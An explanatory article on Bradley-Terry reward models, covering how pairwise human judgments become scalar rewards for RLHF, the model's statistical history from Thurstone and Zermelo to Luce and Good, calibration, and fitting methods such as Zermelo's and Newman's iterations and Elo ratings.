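# Bradley-Terry reward models: learning a scalar reward from pairwise comparisons, calibrating it and testing it

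## What a Bradley-Terry reward model is

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things. It gives each item, such as a brand of coffee or a paragraph of text, a single number, and it assumes that the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their numbers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had reached the same model in the 1920s while working on tournament results. A Bradley-Terry reward model is a neural network that gives such a number to each of a language model's responses. Developers fit it to people's choices between two responses, then train the language model to write responses that get high numbers.

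Suppose a prompt asks why bread rises and gets three responses. Response A is short and correct, B is correct but rambles, and C confuses yeast with baking powder. A judge (a person here, though it can be another AI model) sees two responses at a time and says which is better. The judge compares each pair thirty times, forgetting the earlier answers in between. A wins 20 of 30 against B, B wins 20 of 30 against C, and A wins 24 of 30 against C. The totals rank A first and C last. But if the answers are independent, a single round of three comparisons gives the order A, B, C only about 36% of the time. About 18% of the time it gives a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so no response ranks first.

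Real people are about this inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time, three days after the first, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small sample, but we would expect people to be more consistent when the difference is bigger. As a rough guide, a judge who picks the favored response 80% of the time, independently each time, will repeat a choice 68% of the time.

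Some of the noise may come from judges who have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats repeat answers that agree only about half the time as a sign that the judge probably has no attitude on the question. A judge who finds two responses equally good would also choose each about half the time, so the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases the same way.

### Why comparisons and not ratings

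Scores out of ten are hard to compare, because one person's seven is another person's five, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. Either-or answers avoid these problems, though they are noisy and ought to carry less information.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tried both methods in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each worker to compare items or give numbers, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, including 6% against 17% for the areas of circles, 13% against 17% for people's ages in photographs, and 40% against 42% for counting spelling mistakes. They had a higher error rate for advertising tag-lines, 44% against 42%, but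 tag-lines have no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. Comparing took between 44% and 73% as long as rating, depending on the task.

Different workers did those two jobs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used the same people and items for both. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, which would favor the comparisons, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the team equalized the number of judgments.

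Comparisons come without a scale. To put the paintings on a 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the ratings on which their experts agreed. The choice between ratings and comparisons may also change what gets measured, as well as how noisily. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the ratings that annotators gave to responses one at a time were inconsistent with the ratings they gave to two responses side by side in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they see two responses together.

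For language models, the usual compromise is a graded comparison with five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often discard the grades before training and keep only which response was preferred.

### The formula

The older literature writes the model with strengths, which are positive numbers. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of their combined strength:

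P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce the bread example exactly. A beats B with probability 4/6, or 20 times in 30. B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 24 times in 30. The first two probabilities determine the third. If A is a 2-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favorite over C, A must be a 4-to-1 favorite over C. If the judge had picked A over C 29 times in 30, no three strengths would have matched all the totals.

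Machine learning uses scores instead. A score r is the natural logarithm of a strength, so that s = exp(r), and the same formula becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Substituting exp(r) for each strength and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_i) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). This is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), applied to the difference in rewards. It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Other S-shaped curves would work similarly, and the reasons for using this one come from work in psychology and statistics between 1927 and 1959.

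Running the formula backwards shows what a score gap is:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r_i − r_j

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that i wins to the probability that it loses. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, as in the bread example, so log-odds add.

| Score gap | Odds | Probability that the judge prefers the higher-scored item |
|---|---|---|
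| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The first unit of score gap adds 23 percentage points to the predicted probability that the judge prefers the higher-scoring option, and the third adds only 7. As the gap grows further, the probability approaches 100%, which is slightly too high because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability can't exceed 95%, and a gap of 3 gives about 91%.

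The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify where the noise in the judgments comes from. In the bread example, it came from one judge who wavered. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the same equation from judges who each have fixed biases and never waver, so the only randomness is in which judge gets the question. A predicted 67% can therefore mean that one judge would choose an option about two times in three, or that about two thirds of judges would always choose it.

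*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some strong assumptions behind the formula. The formula assumes that one number per response is enough, that only the difference between the numbers matters, and that the answers for different pairs are independent and unaffected by who is judging. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. A single round of noisy answers can break transitivity without contradicting the model, as the 18% of circular rounds showed, but the model cannot represent a circle that persists in the long-run totals.

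Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, because (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. Scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for the three bread responses give the same predictions as 11.39, 10.69 and 10. A score of 10 therefore means nothing on its own, and zero is not a neutral point. Researchers choose where to center the scores by convention. Shah and colleagues require the scores to add up to zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to have an average of zero.

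Judges normally compare language model responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response about bread, but not to those about tax law, wouldn't change how well the model fits the comparisons. The data therefore don't directly support the claim that a bread response scoring 10 is better than a tax response scoring 2.

### From scores to a reward model

A table of scores works for chess players because each of them plays many games. It also works for ranking whole language models. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the outputs of two models, which had compared 130 models through more than 1.7 million votes. But an individual response typically takes part in only one comparison, and developers want scores for responses that nobody has judged yet. A reward model therefore computes the score from the text. It is usually a language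 model with a small added final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probabilities it gives, through the logistic formula, to the judges' actual choices.

Fitting the reward model is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues set out the loop for simulated robots and Atari games. The policy, meaning the agent in training, acts; people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long; a network fits a reward to their choices; and the policy trains to maximize that reward, which produces new clips to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. In Lambert's outline for language models, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward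 model, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this later stage of training, developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems, and they use RLHF mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to state as a rule.

### Three ways to read a score

Suppose a reward model gives the bread responses A, B and C scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. People draw three different conclusions from scores like these: A is better than B and B is better than C; A beats C by twice as much as it beats B; and a judge will choose A over B 67% of the time. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence. The order stays the same under any transformation that keeps larger scores larger. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same only when we add a constant to every score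 or multiply every score by a positive constant. The probabilities stay the same only when we add a constant. For example, multiplying the three scores by 3 preserves the order and the relative gaps but raises the chance of A over B from 67% to 89%.

**Order.** Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, since its job is to pick out the good ones. Pairwise accuracy tests this by measuring the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Noisy judges limit how high that share can be. Even a reward model that ordered the bread responses perfectly would agree with only 64 of the judge's 90 answers, or 71%.

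Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only their order. Training a policy to maximize its average reward also requires the sizes of the reward gaps, because an improvement on one prompt may make responses to another worse, and the gap sizes determine which prompt the policy favors. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that comparisons can supply those sizes. In their example, one pair of responses differs only by an obvious spelling error, while in another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Judges will choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same large gap.

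As a direct measure of importance, five people stated how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. Rewards fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than rewards fitted to choices alone. Some of that advantage is built in, because the test used the same kind of answer that the first set of rewards was fitted to. The payments were also hypothetical. But the spelling example doesn't depend on this experiment, and it seems hard to rebut as evidence that how often people prefer something and how much they care about it are separate quantities.

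**Probabilities.** A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response should win about 70% of the time. A model can be accurate without being calibrated. The tripled scores, for example, keep every pair in the same order but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Testing calibration means grouping many pairs by predicted probability and counting the outcomes in each group. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) runs a test of this kind on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts mostly come with four responses, one of them marked correct. This test compares the probabilities with correctness rather than with the votes of human judges.

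*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if the judges' choices follow some set of Bradley-Terry scores, the best possible fit recovers the true probabilities for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. Otherwise, the fit returns the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighted towards the pairs that judges compared most often. Both results assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to express the best fit. Even a perfectly calibrated model could give the spelling error and the dangerous advice the same score gap, so calibration would not show how much better one response is than another.

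Calibration also depends on which pairs are compared. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that an AI judge's probabilities can be right on average for one distribution of comparisons but not for another. RLHF changes the distribution by design, because the policy learns to write responses unlike the ones people originally compared.

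## Turning noisy choices into a numerical scale, 1927 to 1959

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used the inconsistency of human judges to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting.

Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a judge looks at it. When comparing two items, the judge picks the one that makes the larger impression at that moment. An item's place on the scale is its most common impression. The closer two items are on the scale, the more their impressions overlap and the more often the judge picks the lower one.

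Suppose the impressions follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. The distance between items 1 and 2 is then

S_1 − S_2 = x_12 × √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

σ_1 and σ_2 measure how much impressions of each item vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. A generous mood, for example, might raise both. x_12 is the observed share of wins, converted to standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 84% becomes about 1.

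This has too many unknowns for a small experiment. Even if r is the same for every pair, a judge must compare at least five items, which give ten pairs for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore listed several simplifications. In the simplest, Case V, every item's impressions vary by the same amount, so only the scale values have to be found. He thought it suitable for "rather coarse scaling". Case V is also the version closest to the Bradley-Terry model, which also gives each item a single number and doesn't allow for differences in spread.

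Those differences can affect the distances on the scale. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as impressions of B. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Case V and Bradley-Terry would both make the two distances equal.

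Thurstone's method works even for questions with no right answer, such as which of two handwriting samples is better. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he points out that his proportions count similar judgments, and that nobody has to decide which judgments are correct. He later scaled the seriousness of criminal offenses, as he recalls in *The Measurement of Value*. He was more careful about pooling many people's answers, and thought it safe to treat a group's impressions as normally distributed provided that the group wasn't split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items.

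### Why judges have to make mistakes

A perfect balance comparing weights of 1, 2 and 100 grams would show only their order, and it would give the same results for weights of 1, 99 and 100 grams. A person lifting the second set by hand would often confuse 99 grams with 100 but hardly ever confuse 1 gram with 99, so the rates of confusion give information about how far apart the weights are.

If A beats B every time, any positive score gap puts them in the right order, but a larger gap always fits the results slightly better, so no finite gap fits best.

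So the judges' noise serves as the unit of measurement. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, which is a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.1. With more careful judges, whose impressions vary half as much, the gap doubles to 2.2 and A wins 90% of the time, although neither item has changed. Gaps from two groups of judges are therefore comparable only if the groups are about equally noisy.

### Chess players and their strengths

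Chess organizers had a similar problem. They ranked players by total points, and writers in chess journals argued about whether this was fair, or whether someone who did well against strong opponents should rank above someone who collected easy points against weak ones. The mathematician Edmund Landau took up the question in his first publication, as *Landau on Chess Tournaments* (2022) recounts.

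Ernst Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, from the late 1920s, applies the strength form of the Bradley-Terry formula to chess players. Zermelo, now better known for set theory, was mostly concerned with uneven tournaments, in which some pairs meet more often than others. He looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable and worked out a step-by-step procedure for finding them.

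Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, remarks that Zermelo simply asserted the formula. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924, won by Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion. Lasker wrote to him in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Zermelo didn't stress that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds, and he missed that the logarithms of the strengths form a linear scale, which is the scale reward models now use.

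Little work followed for about 25 years. When Bradley and Terry published the formula again in 1952, they didn't cite Zermelo and may not have known of him. *Paired Comparisons*, a later survey by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sports as the main places where people had used such methods. Arpad Elo based his chess ratings on the same model, and the World Chess Federation has used them since the early 1970s.

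### Good's rule: odds multiply

The statistician I. J. Good came to the formula through a practical complaint. The British Chess Federation had a grading system under which it always paid to play an opponent whose mark was more than 500 points above one's own. Good's *On the Marking of Chess-Players* (1955) proposed a replacement with some theory behind it. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace one derivation of the model to his assumption that odds multiply along a chain:

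odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k)

The rest takes a few lines. Choose any item m as a yardstick and define each item's strength as its odds against m, so that s_i = odds(i over m). The odds of m over j are the reciprocal of the odds of j over m, or 1/s_j. Going from i to j by way of m therefore gives

odds(i over j) = s_i × (1/s_j) = s_i / s_j

and odds of s_i to s_j mean a probability of s_i / (s_i + s_j).

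Hamilton and colleagues pass on an argument from Thomas Jech for why odds should multiply. Suppose A and C never meet, but both play B. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts as a win for A over C. If C beats B and B beats A, it counts as a win for C. Any other pair of results counts for neither. When A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A gets the win in 9 rounds out of 16 and C gets it in 1. The odds of A beating C are therefore 9 to 1, the product of the two 3-to-1 odds.

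Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The claim does seem too strong, because the argument shows how to score an indirect comparison, but the result might differ when A and C actually meet. Thurstone's Case V also has a chain rule, in which the converted proportions x add up, and Jech's argument doesn't rule out Case V as a description of real judges.

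### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, started from choices among any number of options. His choice axiom of 1959 requires that the odds of choosing one item over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If customers in a café choose coffee twice as often as tea when milk is also on the menu, they should still do so when the milk runs out.

In symbols, let p_T(i) be the probability of choosing i from the full set T. The probability of choosing i from a smaller set S is then

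p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S)

The Bradley-Terry model is the case where S contains just two items and p_T(i) is the strength of item i. The three responses about bread had strengths 4, 2 and 1, so a judge picking the best of all three would choose A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. Without C, the probabilities for A and B become 4/6 and 2/6, as before.

In terms of scores, the probability of choosing item i is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_k) over the available items. In machine learning, this is called the softmax function. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* notes that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly relies on the same rule.

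The axiom also extends to full rankings. Let the judge choose the best item, remove it, choose the best of the rest, and continue until nothing is left. Statisticians call the result the Plackett-Luce model, after Luce and Robin Plackett. For the bread responses, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38%

Three separate comparisons can form a cycle, but a ranking can't. The two models still agree on the probability for each pair. For example, the probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B add up to 2/3, the same as in a direct comparison of A and B.

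The probability of a ranking also depends on whether the judge works from best to worst or from worst to best. With the same probabilities for each pair, the ranking B, A, C has a probability of 23% if the judge picks the best response first and works down, but 19% if the judge removes the worst first and works up. Anyone who fits Plackett-Luce to rankings is therefore also assuming something about how the judges made them.

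### The trouble with near-duplicates

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the standard objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with numbers. A traveler can take a train or one of three buses that differ only in color. Offered the train and any single bus, the traveler takes the bus 60% of the time. Offered all four, a traveler who doesn't care about color would presumably still take the train 40% of the time, and each bus 20%.

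Luce's axiom doesn't allow this. Each bus has 3-to-2 odds against the train, so the strengths are 3, 3, 3 and 2. Painting some buses a different color would therefore cut the train's share from 40% to 2/11, or 18%.

Gul and colleagues repair the rule by having the traveler choose between attributes first. "Bus" gets a weight of 3 and "train" a weight of 2, so the traveler takes a bus 3 times in 5, choosing each color equally often. It is hard to know which attributes people care about. These have to be inferred from their choices, since a traveler who loves red buses would not treat the buses as duplicates.

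A similar problem arises even when judges only ever see two items at a time. Suppose a judge compares a paragraph with one obvious spelling error, the same paragraph with the error corrected, and a bulleted list on the same subject. The judge may be torn between paragraphs and lists, and choose the list about half the time against either paragraph, but would nearly always choose the corrected paragraph over the uncorrected one. Bradley-Terry can't represent this. If both paragraphs tie with the list, all three have the same score, so the corrected paragraph should beat the uncorrected one only half the time.

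Thurstone's full equation can account for this. The two paragraphs share almost everything, so the correlation r between their impressions is close to 1, and a tiny difference in quality is enough to decide nearly every comparison. Case V and Bradley-Terry can't account for it because they treat all pairs with the same score gap as equally hard to compare.

### Gumbel noise

Good's rule and Luce's axiom are both conditions on probabilities, with no theory of what happens in a judge's mind. Thurstone's model of random impressions can produce the same formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one.

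Let item i's impression be r_i + G_i, where r_i is its score and G_i is independent noise with

P(G_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of unusually strong impressions. To see why it works, let T_i = exp(−(r_i + G_i)). A larger impression means a smaller T_i, so the judge picks the item with the smallest T_i. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives P(T_i > t) = exp(−s_i t), where s_i = exp(r_i) is the item's strength. So T_i is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant average rate s_i.

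The comparison is now a race between two alarm clocks that ring at random, one at rate s_i and the other at rate s_j. Item i wins if its clock rings first:

P(i over j) = ∫ s_i exp(−s_i t) exp(−s_j t) dt = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The first factor covers clock i ringing at time t, and the second covers clock j still being silent. In the language of statistics, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. Add more clocks and the chance of ringing first becomes Luce's rule. The order in which they all ring gives the Plackett-Luce model.

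Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found this result in the 1960s. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, then showed that other noise distributions also work for pairs, although they are rather contrived. If judges also choose from sets of three, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom. So even a perfect fit to pairwise comparisons wouldn't show that judges have Gumbel noise.

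Hamilton and colleagues credit W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh with a 1967 explanation that makes the Gumbel distribution less arbitrary. It treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the impression is roughly normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, it follows a Gumbel distribution under fairly broad conditions, which gives Bradley-Terry. This explanation would be hard to check for judgments such as a comparison of two paragraphs, and I. J. Good's derivation of the formula doesn't need it.

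### How much the curve matters

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. How often should A beat C?

Suppose A is chosen over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so A should be chosen over C 90% of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V, each 75% converts to 0.674 standard deviations, and the two add to 1.349, which converts back to about 91%. Yellott also describes a model published in 1969 by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which an animal can choose an item only when a fluctuating level of excitation passes that item's threshold. That model gives 87.5%.

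| Model | A over C, after two steps of 75% | First over last, after four steps of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins's threshold model | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 98.8% |
| Thurstone's Case V | 91.1% | 99.7% |

Even if we knew both 75% figures exactly, we would need about 2,800 comparisons of A with C for the difference between 90% and 91.1% to reach two standard errors. Luce published a table in 1959 showing that his predictions for pairs were almost the same as Thurstone's. According to Yellott, Dawkins reported a large amount of data on pairs that all three models fit very well.

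The curves diverge over longer distances. After four steps, the weakest item beats the strongest about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 290 under Case V. The choice of curve therefore matters for estimating the probability of a rare upset. For ordinary pairs, convenience seems a good enough reason to choose the logistic.

The assumption of a single scale matters much more than the shape of the curve. All three models put A above B and B above C on one line, so A must be further from C than B is. With any rising curve, including the logistic and the normal, A has to beat C more than 75% of the time. But A could win only 60% if judges compared A with B on accuracy, B with C on tone, and A with C on length. All three models would then be wrong, and thirty comparisons would usually be enough to tell 60% from 90%.

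### What win totals leave out

Bradley-Terry also gives an answer to the question in the chess journals, and the answer may disappoint anyone who has beaten a champion. To find the probability of a whole set of independent results, we multiply together a term for each comparison:

exp(r_winner) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The numerators multiply to exp(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + ...), where w_i is the total number of wins for item i. The denominators depend on which items were compared, but not on which won. So once we know the schedule of comparisons, the win totals hold all the information about the scores that the results contain. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

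In a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank players by total wins, as Zermelo proved. A win over the strongest player counts the same as a win over the weakest. In an uneven tournament, a player gets credit for facing strong opponents, but which of them the player beat still makes no difference.

Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that the converse also holds, so if only the win totals matter, the probabilities must follow Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves everyone with the same number of wins. The two sets of results must then be equally probable, which means a cycle is as likely in one direction as in the other. That condition is another form of Good's rule, which leads back to Bradley-Terry. In the bread example, each direction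 has a probability of 4/45, and the two together make up the 18% of rounds that end in a cycle.

The drawback is that very different results can produce identical scores. Suppose judges compare three responses, A, B and C, thirty times per pair, and every pair splits 15 to 15. Suppose instead that A beats B every time, B beats C every time, and C beats A every time. Each response has 30 wins out of 60 in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. That prediction is exactly right for the first set of results but badly wrong for the second, and readers can see the error only in the full table of who beat whom.

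## Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood, from Zermelo to Newman

A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the win totals and the schedule of comparisons, but how to turn these into scores isn't obvious when the schedule is uneven. Suppose four teams play 22 games. Each row of this table shows one team's wins against the teams in the columns.

| | A | B | C | D | Wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
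| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |

A never played C, and B never played D. B won the most games, but D won a larger share of its games. Zermelo's approach, now called maximum likelihood, is to choose the scores that make these 22 results most probable.

### Expected wins equal observed wins

Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j, W_i the total number of wins for i, and n_ij the number of games between i and j. The probability of all the results together is a product with one factor per game, so its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

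L = Σ W_i r_i − Σ n_ij log(exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The first sum runs over teams and the second over pairs of teams. The scores that maximize L also maximize the probability itself. At the maximum, the slope of L with respect to every score is zero:

W_i − Σ_j n_ij P(i over j) = 0

The sum over j is team i's expected number of wins under the model. So the best scores are the ones that make every team's expected wins equal its actual wins.

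L can't have several separate peaks. To see why, change all the scores at once, moving each r_i at a steady rate d_i. The second derivative of L along this path is

−Σ n_ij P(i over j) P(j over i) (d_i − d_j)²

This is never positive, so L is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards in any direction. If a chain of games connects every team to every other, L is flat only when all the d_i are equal, which adds the same constant to every score. Any method that reaches the maximum will therefore find the same score gaps, provided that a maximum exists. It doesn't exist if a team wins every game, because that team has no finite best score. L is not concave in the strengths, though. When a team of strength s loses to an opponent of strength 1, the game contributes −log(1 + s), which curves upwards, so scores are the better choice for general-purpose optimization software.

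Here is the solution for the four teams, with the strengths scaled so that their product is 1.

| Team | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.640 | −0.45 |
| B | 1.043 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.660 | −0.42 |
| D | 2.270 | 0.82 |

We can check this for D. Its chance of beating A is 2.270 / (2.270 + 0.640), or 78.0%, and its chance of beating C is 77.5%. Over five games against A and four against C, that gives 3.9 + 3.1 = 7 expected wins, which is the number D got. B and D never played each other, but the fitted scores give D a probability of 2.270 / (2.270 + 1.043), or 69%, of beating B.

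### Zermelo's iteration and Newman's

No general formula solves the condition for the maximum. Zermelo wrote the condition in terms of strengths, W_i = Σ_j n_ij s_i / (s_i + s_j), and rearranged it to s_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]. Because s_i still appears on the right, he started from a guess, used the right-hand side to compute a new strength for each player, and repeated this until the strengths stopped changing.

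Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts from the same condition but groups the games differently. Each win over j adds 1 − P(i over j) to the gap between i's actual and expected wins, and each loss to j subtracts P(i over j). At the maximum, these two totals balance:

Σ_j w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j) = Σ_j w_ji s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Dividing by everything on the right except the s_i in the numerator gives a second iteration. The two are

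| Method | New value of s_i |
|---|---|
| Zermelo | Σ_j w_ij ÷ Σ_j [(w_ij + w_ji) / (s_i + s_j)] |
| Newman | Σ_j [w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j)] ÷ Σ_j [w_ji / (s_i + s_j)] |

We can fit responses A and B from the bread example on their own. A won 20 of their 30 comparisons, so it should end up twice as strong as B. Both strengths start at 1. Newman's formula gives A a strength of 10/5 = 2, then uses that value to give B a strength of 1, so the ratio is exactly right after one round. Zermelo's formula gives ratios of 1.71, 1.93 and 1.98 after one, two and three rounds.

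The difference comes from how much of an item's error remains after each update. If all the other strengths are already correct and the results match the model perfectly, w_ij / w_ji equals the true strength of i divided by s_j. Every term on the top of Newman's fraction is then the true strength of i times the matching term on the bottom, so the fraction gives the true strength in one update, however wrong the old value was. With Zermelo's formula, close to the solution, an item that wins 99% of its comparisons against opponents that all have the same strength keeps 99% of its error after each update, so it takes about 70 rounds to halve the error. Newman's iteration also needs several rounds in practice, because real results don't match the model perfectly and the other strengths start out wrong.

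Newman tested both methods on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 players and 50,000 games. He ran each method until every player's chance of beating an average player was within one in a million of its final value. Zermelo's iteration took about 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. The simulation probably favors Newman's method, because the best of the 1,000 players would win about 99% of their games, and Zermelo's iteration is slowest when win rates are that high. The advantage was smaller on real data, but Newman's method was faster every time. For 247,531 human judgments of which of two photographed faces was older, it needed 22 rounds rather than 911 and took 11 seconds rather than over eight minutes. The smallest gain was a factor of 3.4, for plays in American football.

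Newman could not prove that his method is always faster. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, prove that it is the fastest of a family that includes Zermelo's, but only for a special case. In that case, the items fall into two groups, all comparisons are between the groups, and the results match the model. They also show that updating the strengths one at a time matters a great deal. In the bread example, updating both strengths at once with Newman's formula gives 2 and 0.5, then 1 and 1, then 2 and 0.5 again, so the ratio alternates between 4 and 1 and never reaches 2. Zermelo's iteration doesn't have this problem, so replacing it with Newman's in existing code can prevent convergence if the code updates all the strengths at once.

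In 2004 David Hunter described Zermelo's iteration as a minorize-maximize algorithm, which repeatedly maximizes a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. This description makes the iteration easier to adapt to other versions of the model, though no faster. Newton's method, another way to reach the maximum, uses the curvature of L to choose each step. According to Newman, it is usually the fastest method when there are few items, but the time per step grows with the cube of the number of items.

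Spectral methods use a random walk that moves from item i to item j at a rate proportional to how often j beats i. If the model holds and the walk spends time at each item in proportion to its strength s, the flow from i to j is proportional to s_i × s_j / (s_i + s_j). The flow from j to i is the same, so these proportions are stable, and the long-run share of time spent at each item can be used to estimate its strength. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, cite proofs that a suitably weighted spectral method, run in two steps, can be as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. They also note that the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison has a +1 for one item and a −1 for the other, so standard statistical software can fit it.

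Newman's rearrangement also works for rankings of more than two items. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) uses it to fit the Plackett-Luce model to World Cup groups, sushi surveys and other data. Fitting whole rankings generally predicted new results better than splitting them into pairs first, though it made no difference for elections at the American Psychological Association.

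### Elo ratings

Elo's chess ratings come from climbing the same log-likelihood one game at a time. For a single game, the slope of L with respect to a player's score is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the probability of winning. Elo's rule moves the rating R_i in proportion to this slope:

R_i ← R_i + K × (result − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. K sets the size of the step. With K = 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal, 18 for beating someone rated 400 points higher, and 2 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

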